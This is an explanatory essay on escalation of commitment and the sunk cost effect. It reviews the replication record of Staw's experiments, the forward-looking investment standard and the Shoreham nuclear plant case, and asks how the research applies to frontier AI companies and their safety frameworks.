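# Escalation of commitment and self-justification in frontier AI companies

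## What is escalation of commitment, and when is persistence reasonable?

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing, beyond what its future prospects warrant. De-escalation means reducing or ending that commitment. Psychologists and management researchers have studied escalation since the 1970s, largely through laboratory tasks in which volunteers divide a budget between imaginary business projects, but also through histories of wars, public works and corporate research programs. More recently, people have asked whether it occurs in the companies that build the most capable AI models, several of which say they exist to make that technology go well.

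A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. Everyone has sunk costs, and having them is not a mistake. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) gave the name "sunk cost effect" to people's greater tendency to continue something once they have put resources into it. The paper borrows an example from the economist Richard Thaler. A man wins a free ticket to a football game, and his friend buys one for twelve dollars to go with him. When a blizzard starts, the winner would rather stay home, but the friend wants to go to avoid wasting the twelve dollars, which are gone whether he goes or not.

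Self-justification, by contrast, means interpreting evidence or choosing actions so that one's earlier decisions still look right. A manager who closes a program and then keeps telling colleagues that it would have worked with a better budget is justifying herself without escalating. A minister may escalate without considering past spending, because cancelling a project would lose the government seats in a shipbuilding town. Evidence of one of the three therefore doesn't establish the others.

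Some definitions of escalation don't require the decision to be a mistake. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) defines it as continued commitment to an initial choice despite increasingly negative outcomes. Under this definition, a sound decision to continue through a bad year counts as escalation, so the term is not in itself a criticism. The stricter definition, which treats escalation as an error, requires a judgment about future prospects, and that is much harder to establish than whether someone continued.

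### From dissonance to escalation

The psychological explanation of escalation goes back to Leon Festinger, who proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs and conduct clash, and that they often relieve it by changing the belief. Barry Staw, an organizational psychologist, applied this idea to business decisions in his 1976 paper "Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy", where students put more money into a failing division if they had picked it themselves. Staw interpreted this pattern, known as the responsibility effect, as self-justification. His 1981 synthesis added the social norm that favors consistency, along with people's expectations of how likely and how valuable future results are. Even this early model therefore allowed for people who persist because they expect it to be worthwhile.

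Festinger's theory has since lost some of its support. Its most famous case was a small group around Dorothy Martin, who in 1954 predicted a great flood and a rescue by flying saucers. *When Prophecy Fails*, by Festinger and his co-authors, reported that the group responded to the failed prediction by recruiting converts. According to Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Martin recanted, the group dissolved and the proselytizing stopped. In the theory's main laboratory test, students write an essay against their own opinion, some by choice and some under instruction, and the theory predicts that those with a choice will shift their opinion more. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced Compliance Paradigm* (2024) found no such difference, though students who wrote the contrary essay did end with different attitudes from students who wrote a neutral one. According to the Association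 for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers, one of the replicators, took the second result as support for the theory's core. The failure to find an effect of choice matters for escalation because Staw's account depends on personal choice. His claim therefore has to rest on the escalation experiments themselves, with little support from Festinger's theory.

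Arkes and Blumer distinguished the sunk cost effect from dissonance because people in dissonance experiments come to like the tedious thing they did, whereas investors in a failing project are usually distressed by it. They argued instead that people keep investing because they do not want to appear wasteful. But they also wrote that further spending lets a person avoid admitting that the earlier money was wasted. That is close to self-justification, so the two effects are less distinct than they suggested.

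### The forward-looking standard

If past spending should not decide the matter, something else must. Statman and Caldwell (1987), in *Applying Behavioral Finance to Capital Budgeting*, state the rule of standard financial theory: compare the net present value of continuing with the net present value of stopping. Net present value is the sum of expected future receipts less expected future costs, with later amounts discounted. Leaving the discounting aside, one should continue when

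B(continue) − C(continue) > B(stop) − C(stop),

where B stands for future benefits and C for future costs. Stopping has entries of its own, such as equipment to sell, staff free for other work, or penalties to pay. Money already spent would appear as the same subtraction on both sides, so it cancels.

Suppose a company has spent 90 million on a project, needs another 10 million to finish it, and can salvage nothing if it stops. If the finished product will be worth 5 million, the company should stop, because finishing would increase its total loss from 90 million to 95 million. If the product will be worth 12 million, the company should finish, even though it should never have started, because finishing would reduce its total loss to 88 million. Whether the company was right to start and whether it is right to finish are separate questions, but an angry shareholder can easily confuse them.

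The 90 million does matter indirectly, because it is why only 10 million remains to be paid. This makes arguments from near-completion hard to judge. Arkes and Blumer quote Senator Sasser, who in November 1981 defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway by saying that ending it so late would be "a serious waste of funds already invested". The late stage would have been a good reason to continue if a small further sum would have bought a useful canal, but Sasser's argument, as he worded it, was about money already spent.

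Disregarding sunk costs can justify doing more as well as quitting. Arkes and Blumer give the example of Thomas Edison, whose lamp factory was running below capacity in the 1880s. He calculated that raising output by 25% would add only 2% to his costs. Although his associates thought it a very poor idea, he made the extra lamps and sold them abroad for less than the average cost of a lamp but far more than each extra lamp cost him.

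### When to persist after bad news

In the example the value of the finished product was known. Usually it is not, and then a further stage of work can be worth buying for what it reveals. Take a project that has disappointed so far. Another stage costs 10 million and has a 30% chance of revealing a project worth 60 million, net of whatever it would cost to complete. Otherwise the company learns that there is nothing there and stops. The expected gain is

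0.3 × 60 − 10 = 8 million.

The company should go ahead, even though it has a 70% chance of losing the 10 million and looking foolish. Option value is economists' term for what the company gains from being able to wait for information before it chooses.

This value depends on stopping when the news is bad. Suppose that in the bad case completing the project would lose another 20 million, and managers, having come so far, would complete it anyway. The calculation becomes 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 20 − 10, an expected loss of 6 million. The stage is no longer worth paying for, even though the odds are the same, because nobody will act on the result.

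Managers should also lower the 30% estimate after a failure. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the project can work and, if it can, a 60% chance that a stage will succeed, which together give the 30%. After one failed stage, the chance that the project can work falls to about 29% by Bayes' rule, and the chance that the next stage succeeds falls to about 17%. The next stage is then worth only about 0.3 million on average. After a second failure, the chance that the next stage succeeds falls to about 8%, and a third stage would lose 5 million on average. A manager who still quotes 30% at that point is escalating, even though each request for funds will look as reasonable as the first.

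Past spending can also be evidence in favor of continuing. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, draws on a 2007 argument by McAfee and colleagues. When a project needs an unknown total amount of work, the work already done often means that success is nearer. A rational firm learns nothing from the amount already invested only if the chance of success at each step is exactly constant. McAfee and colleagues add that a large loss can be a sign of high variance, which raises option value, and that people with little time left have less time to recover the cost of trying something new. Arkes and Blumer accept that continuing to wait for a bus can be rational, since every minute may bring it closer. But a very long wait may also mean that the bus is not running, and a person can't tell which is true from the length of the wait alone.

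### Escalation situations and the "decision dilemma" objection

Dhanda and colleagues define an "escalation situation" by three conditions: people have put resources into an initial choice, they have received negative feedback about it, and they can either continue or withdraw. Staw and Ross's 1987 definition also requires that the consequences of both persisting and withdrawing be uncertain. An eight-inch disk drive project at the Shugart Corporation, described by Statman and Caldwell, met all four conditions. The project began in 1980 and ran late and over budget, while competitors' drives were already going into the computers Shugart had hoped to supply. In August 1982 the finance staff presented a case for ending it, so the company had an opportunity to withdraw. The division's vice president promised lower costs, which nobody could rule out, and the project continued until 1983.

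Michael Bowen, a management researcher, thought these conditions conflicted, because if the outcome is uncertain, no one has established that the course of action is failing. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues complain in *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon* that researchers had never explained how a situation could be both uncertain and failing. In Bowen's view, most supposed escalation is a decision dilemma, in which people face ambiguous feedback, have no agreed standard to judge it by, and reasonably give the project more time. Unless a credible criterion was fixed beforehand, an observer who calls the decision an error is relying on hindsight or on goals that differ from the decision-makers'.

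Their main case is EXPO 86, the world's fair in Vancouver, which Staw and Ross had presented as a prototype of escalation. Its projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion, and the estimated operating loss passed $300 million. But the provincial premier, William Bennett, told Radzicki and colleagues that the fair was meant to bring international attention, tourism, trade and lasting infrastructure. An operating loss does not show that the fair failed by those aims. They also built a computer model of a project manager who keeps blending early estimates of costs and benefits with incoming figures and reinvests according to the result. The model produced what observers would call escalation, even though the manager made no decision error. This shows that such a history is possible, but not that it is common. A good deal of self-justification could also go unnoticed in the blending if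 a manager gives the early estimates too much weight.

A project with an 8% chance of success, when it needs 17% to cover its cost, is both failing and uncertain, which answers part of the objection. That leaves open where the 8% estimate comes from and what counts as success. A leader who can always name another benefit can never be shown to have failed, even if the broader aims are sincere, as Bennett's may have been. The standard for success therefore has to be set before the results arrive.

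Bowen's own evidence is consistent with this. In *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, Bowen (1987) gave 208 students an investment task and varied how clear the feedback was. Those who saw it as clear and negative stopped investing, and a set of decision criteria reduced reinvestment when results fell below the standard. In *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, a later laboratory test of the theory, participants whose early feedback was ambiguous increased their allocations once the news turned bad, while those with clear early feedback did not. Having a standard weakened this effect. Both studies used hypothetical investments in a laboratory.

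The objection also applies to Staw's experiment. Statman and Caldwell point out that his participants received no forecasts of future cash flows, so those who backed the weaker division may have thought it the better prospect. But ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, because in an experiment by Hoskin that they also cite, people were given forecasts and resisted stopping even when the figures favored stopping.

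Gwern is more sceptical still, at least about individuals. Someone who always drops the current project for a more promising one will finish nothing, particularly if new projects look better than they are, and a habit of sticking with things may correct for that. Gwern finds little evidence that this habit seriously harms individuals. He takes the problem more seriously in large organizations, but suspects that competition and politics drive their behaviour more than psychology does. Share prices partly support the concern about organizations. Lockheed's stock rose 18% on the day after the company announced the end of its L-1011 airliner in 1981, and Statman and Caldwell cite wider research in which investors generally welcomed the end of losing projects. Investors evidently thought stopping was worth more than continuing. They may have been reacting to the same ambiguous news as the managers,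 but they had no earlier decision to defend.

### Why the question arises for frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They improve their models mainly by scaling, which means applying more computing power, data and research effort. This requires very large investments made years ahead. Some of that money is sunk in the strict sense, such as the money spent on electricity and staff time for a finished model. Money spent on a data center is different, because the company can rent the data center out or use it to run the models it already has.

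Several of these companies have a safety mission, meaning that they were founded with the stated aim of making advanced AI go safely or benefit humanity. OpenAI's founders announced it in 2015 as a nonprofit research organization intended to benefit humanity, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, giving safety as their reason. Since 2023, leading developers have also published safety frameworks, which are policies on which safeguards a model needs given its capabilities. These may contain if-then commitments. For instance, a company might promise that if a model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company won't release it until specified protections are in place.

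Frontier AI companies clearly meet two of the four conditions for an escalation situation, earlier investment and uncertainty. The other two are disputed. A company can earn more each year while its staff find its models harder to control, so whether the feedback is negative depends on whether one is judging the business or the mission. A company can also decline to train its next model, but people disagree about what that would achieve if its rivals carried on. The experiments on students cannot settle either dispute. Bowen's argument is a reason to look first at the criteria a company wrote down before the results came in, and the most obvious place to find them is its safety framework.

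## What have the experiments found, and do they replicate?

Bowen disputed how to interpret Staw's 1976 experiment, and other researchers have asked whether its results replicate. In the experiment, 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois read about a company whose earnings had fallen for a decade. Some of them acted as its financial officer and chose whether the consumer products or industrial products division would receive $10 million for research and development. The others learned that a different officer had already made this choice. Everyone then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions in any proportion.

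*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reprints the figures from Staw's materials with later dates. At the time of the first decision, both divisions were losing less than a million dollars a year on sales of almost 800 million. Five years later, one was making a profit of 1.28 million and the other was losing 4.16 million. Some students learned that the profitable division had received the 10 million (good results), and the rest learned that the unprofitable one had (bad results). Staw measured how much of the 20 million each student gave to the division that had received the first investment. An even split would have given it 10 million.

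Students who had made the first choice themselves gave that division about 13.0 million (64.8% of the money) after bad results and 9.2 million (46.0%) after good results. The test statistics that Dhanda and colleagues reprint imply that students who had inherited the choice gave an average of roughly 9.5 million after bad results and 8.4 million after good ones, if the groups were equal in size.

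Staw's case for self-justification depended on an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. When the results were bad, students who had made the first choice themselves allocated about 3.5 million more in the second round than those who had not. When the results were good, they allocated only about 0.8 million more. Self-justification predicts this pattern because people have something to defend only if they made the decision and it turned out badly. If students had simply thought that a struggling division needed more money, bad results should have raised the allocation by the same amount whoever had made the first choice. If choosers had just liked their division better, they should have favored it after good results as well. The interaction was also the weakest of the three effects Staw reported, with an F value of 5.56, compared with 14.40 for responsibility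 and 17.93 for the results.

### Repeating Staw's experiment

The first failures to replicate came within ten years. *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) repeated only the condition in which Staw had found the most escalation, where students had chosen the division themselves and it did badly. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the Singers' 96 participants gave the failing division 46% of the money, compared with 64.8% in Staw's experiment. The Singers also measured personality. "Repressors", who tend to keep threatening information out of mind, divided the money about evenly, although they might seem the most likely to defend a bad decision. "Sensitizers", who tend to dwell on such information, moved money away from the failing division.

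Armstrong and colleagues adapted Staw's case materials, changing the investment from research to advertising, and expected to find escalation. In their first experiment, with 79 MBA students, those who received bad news reinvested 57.8% in their original choice and those who received good news reinvested 58.8%. Across seven comparisons with 365 participants, the averages were 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. To test whether people persist because an investment has not yet had time to work, the researchers relabeled the five years of results as five quarters. In both advertising experiments with quarterly figures, participants reinvested somewhat more after bad results, but the differences could have been due to chance. In a product-design version, participants reinvested less after bad results. All the participants had made the first decision themselves, so the experiments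 could not test the effect of responsibility, but they cast doubt on the claim that bad results make people invest more.

Two later teams ran the full design. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated the task into Polish and analyzed 365 responses, after excluding people who rushed through the survey or left it open for very long. Whether participants had made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect (F = 0.05), and neither did the combination of having made it and seeing bad results (F = 0.15). Participants gave more to whichever division was doing well. Białek and colleagues describe this as consistent with Staw, but Staw's students did the opposite. The sample gave an 80% chance of detecting an effect about half as large as Staw's responsibility effect, so bad luck is not a very likely explanation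 for the null result.

Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing, but Białek and colleagues left out this step. Writing a defense may itself commit people to a decision. The omission can't explain all of the failures to replicate, though, because Armstrong and colleagues kept a written explanation and still found no escalation.

Dhanda and colleagues ran the closest replication. They registered their plan in advance and used Staw's materials with 400 adults recruited online. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that participants gave to the division that had received the first investment.

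| Experiment | Own choice, bad results | Inherited choice, bad results | Own choice, good results | Inherited choice, good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staw, 1976 | 13.0 | about 9.5 | 9.2 | about 8.4 |
| Dhanda and colleagues | 8.41 | 6.99 | 11.49 | 9.02 |

The responsibility effect replicated at nearly its original size. Overall, people who had made the first choice gave 0.41 standard deviations more than people who had inherited it, compared with 0.49 in Staw's experiment. But people gave less to a division that had done badly, the reverse of Staw's result, and there was no reliable interaction between responsibility and results. If self-justification were the cause, having made the first choice should add more after bad results than after good ones. It added 1.42 million after bad results and 2.47 million after good ones, although a difference of that size could easily be chance.

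Even the 1.42 million is uncertain on its own. Dhanda and colleagues compared the four groups in pairs and do not list this difference among the reliable ones. Their other comparisons imply a t value of about 2.1 for it, below the 2.6 or so that their correction for multiple tests requires. The overall responsibility effect therefore comes more from people whose choice had succeeded than from people with a failed choice to defend. Participants whose own choice had failed also gave it less than half of the new money, so they did move money away from it, though they were slower to do so than people who had inherited the decision.

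The effect of the results may have reversed because the task tells people so little. Without forecasts, a division with growing losses can look like a bad investment or like the one that needs the money. In the product-design experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, 78 of 127 students wrote afterwards that they would have liked more information. Participants in the marketing experiments typically explained that they wanted to spread the risk or avoid an abrupt change until they knew more. Students in 1976 and online workers in 2018 may have interpreted the same figures differently, which could explain why people invested more after bad results in one experiment and less in the other. It does not explain why the interaction disappeared, because choosers and inheritors within each experiment saw the same figures.

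FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only two attempts to repeat Staw's study. It classifies the Polish study as a failed replication and a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, on whether changing the decision-maker reduces escalation, as mixed. The entry omits Dhanda and colleagues and the attempts from the 1980s and 1990s. Including them would make the record of Staw's full result look worse.

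### Do people persist because they preferred the option all along?

The replication by Dhanda and colleagues fits rather well with a rival explanation from Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, who argued that people stay with an option they chose because they thought it was better to begin with. Nearly all participants who choose for themselves get the division they prefer, but when the experimenter assigns the first choice at random, some get the division they would have rejected. The two groups therefore differ in preference as well as responsibility, and an experiment that manipulates only responsibility can't separate their effects.

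A rough calculation shows how large a difference in preference would be needed to produce the whole of the apparent responsibility effect. Suppose that responsibility had no effect, and that half of the participants who inherited a choice happened to prefer the division they inherited. After bad results, that half would give the division 8.41 million, the same as the choosers. The other half would have to give it about 5.6 million to bring the group's average down to 6.99 million. The difference between the two halves would be about 2.8 million, which seems plausible when people are dividing 20 million. If preference is the explanation, choosers should also favor their division after good results, and they did.

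Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured preferences directly. According to the summary by Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023) in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, responsibility for the initial choice had no effect once the researchers controlled for preference for the initial option. This held both for hypothetical investments and in a task where participants could keep or abandon a strategy they were using.

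A 2012 meta-analysis of many escalation studies, by Sleesman and colleagues, is less favorable to the preference account. They found that preference had only a small effect and concluded that it could not fully explain the responsibility effect. They also compared studies in which participants really made the first decision with studies that only told participants they had made it. If preference were the cause, participants who really chose should escalate more, because only they had picked what they liked, but the meta-analysis found no difference. Doerflinger and colleagues point out that this is also a problem for the responsibility account, since people who really made a decision should feel more responsible for it than people who only imagined making it.

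Whether persistence is a mistake depends partly on which of these explanations is correct. Someone who starts a project because she believes in it will hold out longer against bad news than a successor who never did, and she may be right to. Her belief should still weaken as the evidence accumulates. People who found companies, including AI companies, likewise tend to do so because they believe in the plan. If a founder persists where a newcomer would stop, the reason could be self-justification or an honest difference in their original opinions.

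### Tests with real money

In most of these experiments, people spent imaginary money. Kirby and Davis had earlier tried to add real stakes. Their participants ran a small "company" by solving anagrams with a particular strategy, and those who had chosen the strategy put more money into continuing it after it appeared to fail. But the researchers gave everyone the same false feedback, and the winnings were supposed to become raffle tickets, but every participant received the same number. Doerflinger and colleagues therefore built a task in which each decision changed what participants took home.

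Participants played a card game based on poker against a computer. They held two cards and paid to reveal up to five shared cards one at a time. The price doubled with each card, from 10 points to 160. They could quit at any stage and keep their remaining points. If they played to the end, a win returned twice what they had invested and a loss returned nothing. In half of the rounds, the player inherited early bets that the computer had placed. Unlike in Staw's task, the researchers could calculate the chance of losing from the visible cards, so they could tell when another bet was a poor one.

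In the first experiment, 51 people at a German university played 100 rounds each and were more likely to bet again when they had made the earlier bets themselves than when the computer had. The size of this difference varied with both the odds of losing and the number of earlier bets, in a pattern that does not clearly support self-justification. In two further experiments, the researchers also recorded whether players had preferred the initial investment. Both preference and responsibility made people more likely to reinvest, which counts against the claim that preference alone explains why people reinvest.

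These experiments also compared players' own bets with bets placed by an algorithm that followed the odds correctly. Players were still more likely to reinvest after their own bets, which suggests that having good hands was not their only reason. But people who had not placed the earlier bets more often quit when continuing was worthwhile, so having no stake in an earlier decision does not guarantee good judgment about whether to continue.

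The bonus was at most 7.80 euros, and no board or newspaper would hear about a player's bad bets. The game is good evidence that making a decision can affect the next one when money is at stake, but much weaker evidence that people are protecting their reputation or self-image, because players have little need to defend an earlier bet in a card game.

### Does past spending matter by itself?

Sunk costs could affect decisions even if nobody felt responsible for them. Arkes and Blumer found their largest effect with a story in which participants imagined being president of an airline company that was developing a plane radar could not detect. The company had spent 10 million dollars and the project was 90% complete when a competitor started selling a faster and more economical plane of the same kind. Of 48 participants, 41 would have spent the remaining research money to finish. In another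 version, the plane was only a proposal from an employee, and the company still had the last million dollars of its research budget. Of 60 participants, 10 approved the proposal.

Arkes and Blumer noticed that a plane developed for $1 million might seem inferior to one developed for $10 million, so they changed the proposal to a $10 million plane and got the same answers, 10 in favor and 50 against. The two situations still differ. The president with the unfinished project can get a $10 million plane for another $1 million, while participants considering the new proposal must pay the plane's full cost, whether that is $1 million or $10 million. By the forward-looking standard, finishing is a better bargain than starting, even if the competitor's plane makes both unwise. Part of the difference between 85% and 17% may therefore be a reasonable response to being almost done.

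A cleaner example used two ski trips on the same weekend. Participants imagined having paid 100 dollars for a trip to Michigan and 50 dollars for one to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. Neither ticket was refundable, and 33 of 61 people (54%) chose Michigan. In another version, they had won a free trip and could choose either destination, with the same market prices. Here 44 of 86 people (51%) chose the more expensive trip, although they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. The difference between these two results was not reliable. In the plane story, however, 85% of those who imagined being the president wanted to finish, compared with 64% when the story concerned someone else's company. Arkes and Blumer therefore drew no firm conclusion about whether personal involvement strengthens the effect. The free-trip answers also suggest that people may have used price as a clue to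 quality, in which case their choice of Michigan had less to do with money already spent. When 181 other students answered the original question about the paid trips, only 34% chose Michigan.

The same paper includes a field experiment in which people spent their own money. Arkes and Blumer randomly charged buyers of season tickets to a university theater either the normal 15 dollars or a price 2 or 7 dollars lower. Over the first five plays, the 18 people who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. The groups did not differ reliably over the last five plays. The early difference was statistically significant only in one-sided tests, which check only for an effect in the predicted direction, and the larger discount had no more effect than the smaller one. With 54 people in all, the result is suggestive at best, though later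 writers often describe it as a clear demonstration.

The wish not to appear wasteful can also discourage further spending. In another of Arkes and Blumer's scenarios, participants imagined owning a printing company that could buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for 10,000 dollars. Of those told they had just spent 200,000 dollars on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 would buy it, compared with only 43 of 81 of those told they had just spent the same sum on a new press, although the offer promised the same proportional improvement on the press they had. Some of those who declined wrote that they already had a good, expensive press. Past spending made people turn down a useful investment, so the sunk cost effect and escalation of commitment can't be the same thing.

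Prospect theory offers an explanation that needs neither waste nor pride. In this theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Take the two friends deciding whether to go to the football game in a blizzard, and suppose that a loss of x dollars hurts by √x. Let the game be worth 2 to each of them, and let the storm be as bad as losing 4 dollars. For the man with the free ticket, going is worth 2 − √4 = 0, so he is indifferent. His friend has already lost 12 dollars. If he stays home he has −√12, or about −3.5, and if he goes he has

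2 − √(4 + 12) = −2.

He goes because, after a loss of 12 dollars, the storm adds only about 0.5 to his discomfort. A manager who inherits a losing project could reason the same way if she counts the earlier loss as her own. In the card game, describing outcomes as losses made players more likely to reinvest, which fits this account. In an earlier group experiment by Rutledge, the responsibility effect was larger when the scenario described losses than when it described savings.

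Attempts to confirm the sunk cost effect have had mixed results. Roth and colleagues pooled 98 effect sizes in a 2015 meta-analysis, but most experiments in this field used hypothetical scenarios, as Doerflinger and colleagues note, and averaging such experiments can't show what people do when the consequences are real. According to Białek and colleagues, a 2020 study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral tested the same people with traditional scenarios and with a task that measured their behavior. They showed the usual effect in the scenarios but the reverse in the task, where they continued less after a larger investment. Białek and colleagues cite *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) as a successful replication. Many people do answer the classic questions as Arkes and Blumer reported, but it is much less certain how far the effect carries over to decisions with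 consequences.

### How well supported is self-justification?

Self-justification was meant to explain why responsibility and failure together produce escalation, so failures to replicate that combined effect have weakened it most. Both teams that reran Staw's full design with several hundred people found no interaction between responsibility and failure. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, had already concluded that responsibility and bad results contribute to escalation but are not necessary for it. If people also escalate when they did not make the earlier decision or when nothing has gone wrong, protecting a past decision cannot be the whole explanation.

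One of Arkes and Blumer's results comes closer to showing self-justification. They asked people to estimate the chance that the radar-blank plane would be a financial success. Those who had already spent the $10 million gave an average estimate of 41%, compared with 34% among those considering the new proposal. The first group may have judged the evidence more favorably to make the spending look sensible. But Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led people to continue or followed from their decision to continue. Some participants may also have reasonably expected more from a $10 million plane than from a $1 million one.

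The evidence for anticipated regret, another proposed motive, is no stronger. In an experiment by Wong and Kwong, people imagined waiting for a bus with a bet placed on whether it would come soon. They were more willing to continue the bet if they had made it themselves, and if they knew they would learn the outcome even after withdrawing. Dhanda and colleagues repeated this with 568 people and found neither effect. The responsibility effect therefore failed to replicate here, although the same researchers had found it in Staw's task.

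The responsibility effect has better support than the motive Staw proposed for it. It appeared at close to its original strength in the closest replication and in all three card-game experiments, though not in the Polish study or the imaginary bus-stop scenario. Sunk cost effects also appear repeatedly, at least in hypothetical choices. Knowing who made the first decision and whether they continued is not enough to show self-justification in a particular case. It would help to know what they expected before the results came in, and whether they judged unwelcome results more strictly than welcome ones.

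## Why do organizations keep going when individuals might stop?

The students in Staw's experiment decided alone, in one sitting, and nobody lost a job if they moved the money. A company that wants to end a large project has to deal with lenders, staff, suppliers and sometimes a government. Staw and Jerry Ross, another management researcher, later sorted the causes of escalation into four groups: project, psychological, social and structural.

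Project causes of escalation are features of the project itself. *Project selection and termination* (Meyer, 2012), summarizing Staw's work, says they include whether the losses look temporary, whether more money would help, how large the final payoff could be, what the alternatives are, and what it would cost to close. All of these affect future costs and returns, so a company that persists because of them may be right. The psychological causes include self-justification, the sunk cost effect and overconfidence in one's control over events. Social causes come from other people. A leader who has defended a project in public must also explain any reversal in public, and people tend to admire leaders who hold firm.

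Structural causes lie in the organization's rules, budgets and departments. The project from earlier needs another 10 million and will be worth only 5 million when finished, so finishing it costs the shareholders 5 million. But suppose the head of the division owns a thousandth of the shares and would lose a job paying 300,000 a year if the project closed. Her part of the loss is only 5,000, so she could know every figure and still recommend finishing. Staw later added contextual causes, forces larger than the organization, such as a government that rescues a company of national importance.

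The causes also change as a project ages. According to *Expo 86* (1986), Ross and Staw's study of the Vancouver world's fair, escalation starts with project and psychological causes and can later become mainly structural. People approve the project because they hope for a good return, and after the first bad results they have a decision to defend. Social pressure presumably builds as more outsiders hear about it. By the time the losses are plain, the project may have its own department, lenders and political allies, who would keep it going even if its first sponsor changed his mind. Meyer cites experiments by Brockner and colleagues that fit part of this order, in which economic considerations influenced people more at the start and saving face influenced them more later. If the sequence is right, persuading the leader may be enough to end a young project but not an old one.

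### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Ross and Staw's fullest example is a power plant on Long Island, east of New York City. The New York State Comptroller's *Staff Study* (1996) dates the first plans of the Long Island Lighting Company, known as LILCO, to April 1965. News 12's *Power of the People* puts the announcement in April 1966. The Comptroller's history gives these figures:

| Date | Cost | Capacity | Completion |
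|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $65–75 million (estimate) | not stated | not stated |
| 1967 | $124 million (estimate) | 540 megawatts | expected spring 1973 |
| 1969 | $217 million (estimate) | 820 megawatts | expected 1975 |
| 1973 | $560 million (estimate) | 820 megawatts | expected 1977 |
| Final | $5.6 billion | 820 megawatts | complete in 1985, never in commercial use |

Much of the early increase in the estimate came from making the plant bigger. Between 1967 and 1969 the estimate rose by 75% and the planned capacity by 52%, so the estimated cost per kilowatt rose only from about $230 to $265. By 1973, when construction began, the estimated cost per kilowatt had reached about $680, and the plant's final cost was ten times the 1973 estimate. Interest and other borrowing costs made up $2 billion of the total, and American consumer prices more than doubled between 1973 and 1983. Without the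 borrowing costs and inflation, the plant cost roughly three times the 1973 estimate. This comparison is crude because the 1973 estimate may already have allowed for some of both.

LILCO blamed changing federal safety rules for most of the overrun. Davis (2018), in *Showdown at Shoreham*, a sympathetic history published by the American Nuclear Society, repeats the company's account that contractors would not bid at fixed prices while the rules kept changing, and that workers had to tear out installed equipment, which disturbed the equipment around it. Davis also blames organized opponents, who delayed the first public hearings by six months in 1970. In December 1985 the state's Public Service Commission ruled that management's errors had caused $1.4 billion of the cost and that LILCO's stockholders, not its customers, would have to bear it.

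All of this concerns why the plant became so expensive, which is a separate question from why LILCO kept building it. The second question is hard to answer for most of the period because the Comptroller's history gives no estimates between the one from 1973 and the final cost. To judge when LILCO should have stopped, we would need to know what it thought in, say, 1978 that the remaining work would cost and the electricity would be worth.

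The last years are clearer. By 1983 LILCO had finished the major construction, but the backup diesel generators failed in a test. That same year Suffolk County, where the plant stood, withdrew from evacuation planning, and federal regulators would not license full operation without an evacuation plan. LILCO therefore had a nearly complete plant that it might never be allowed to run.

In August 1985 it ran the reactor at up to 5% of capacity. Even such a brief test makes fuel and machinery radioactive, so it raised the cost of giving up. LILCO's officials later told the Comptroller that they had thought a full license probable and that waiting would only have added to the cost. This can be a sound argument. Dismantling the plant eventually cost $181.5 million and disposing of the fuel $115 million, or roughly $300 million together. If *p* was the chance that the plant would open and *D* the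 money saved by opening it sooner, the test was worth the risk when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × 300 million.

If the plant had a 75% chance of opening, the saving had to exceed $100 million. The people estimating that chance had spent twenty years on the plant.

A hurricane in September 1985 cut off power across Long Island, and customers were furious at LILCO's response. The Chernobyl accident followed in April 1986. That July the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority, a public body, to close Shoreham and gave it the power to take over LILCO. LILCO's board rejected three offers for the company in 1988. In 1989 the company settled with Governor Mario Cuomo and agreed never to run the plant. In return, the state allowed a temporary rate increase and promised to restore the company's credit. Federal regulators still granted the full license in April 1989, as LILCO's managers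 had expected, but the managers had misjudged the state and their own customers.

Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, took the case as support for their account of how the causes of escalation change over time. The finances fit that account well. LILCO said that it could not charge customers for interest on its construction loans during construction, so cancelling the plant threatened to leave it with the debt and no electricity to sell. Even a manager who had always opposed the project would have faced that problem. The company gave up the plant once the state had arranged for customers to pay most of the bill, which in 1994 added an average of $424 to each household's electricity costs. There are also signs of social pressure. In a 1982 brochure, LILCO accused its opponents of sabotaging the licensing process, and closing the plant would have meant conceding to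 them. Self-justification is much harder to find in the record. The Comptroller writes of LILCO's "dogged determination", but that may have come from pride, concern about solvency, or both.

### Expo 86 and the Denver baggage system

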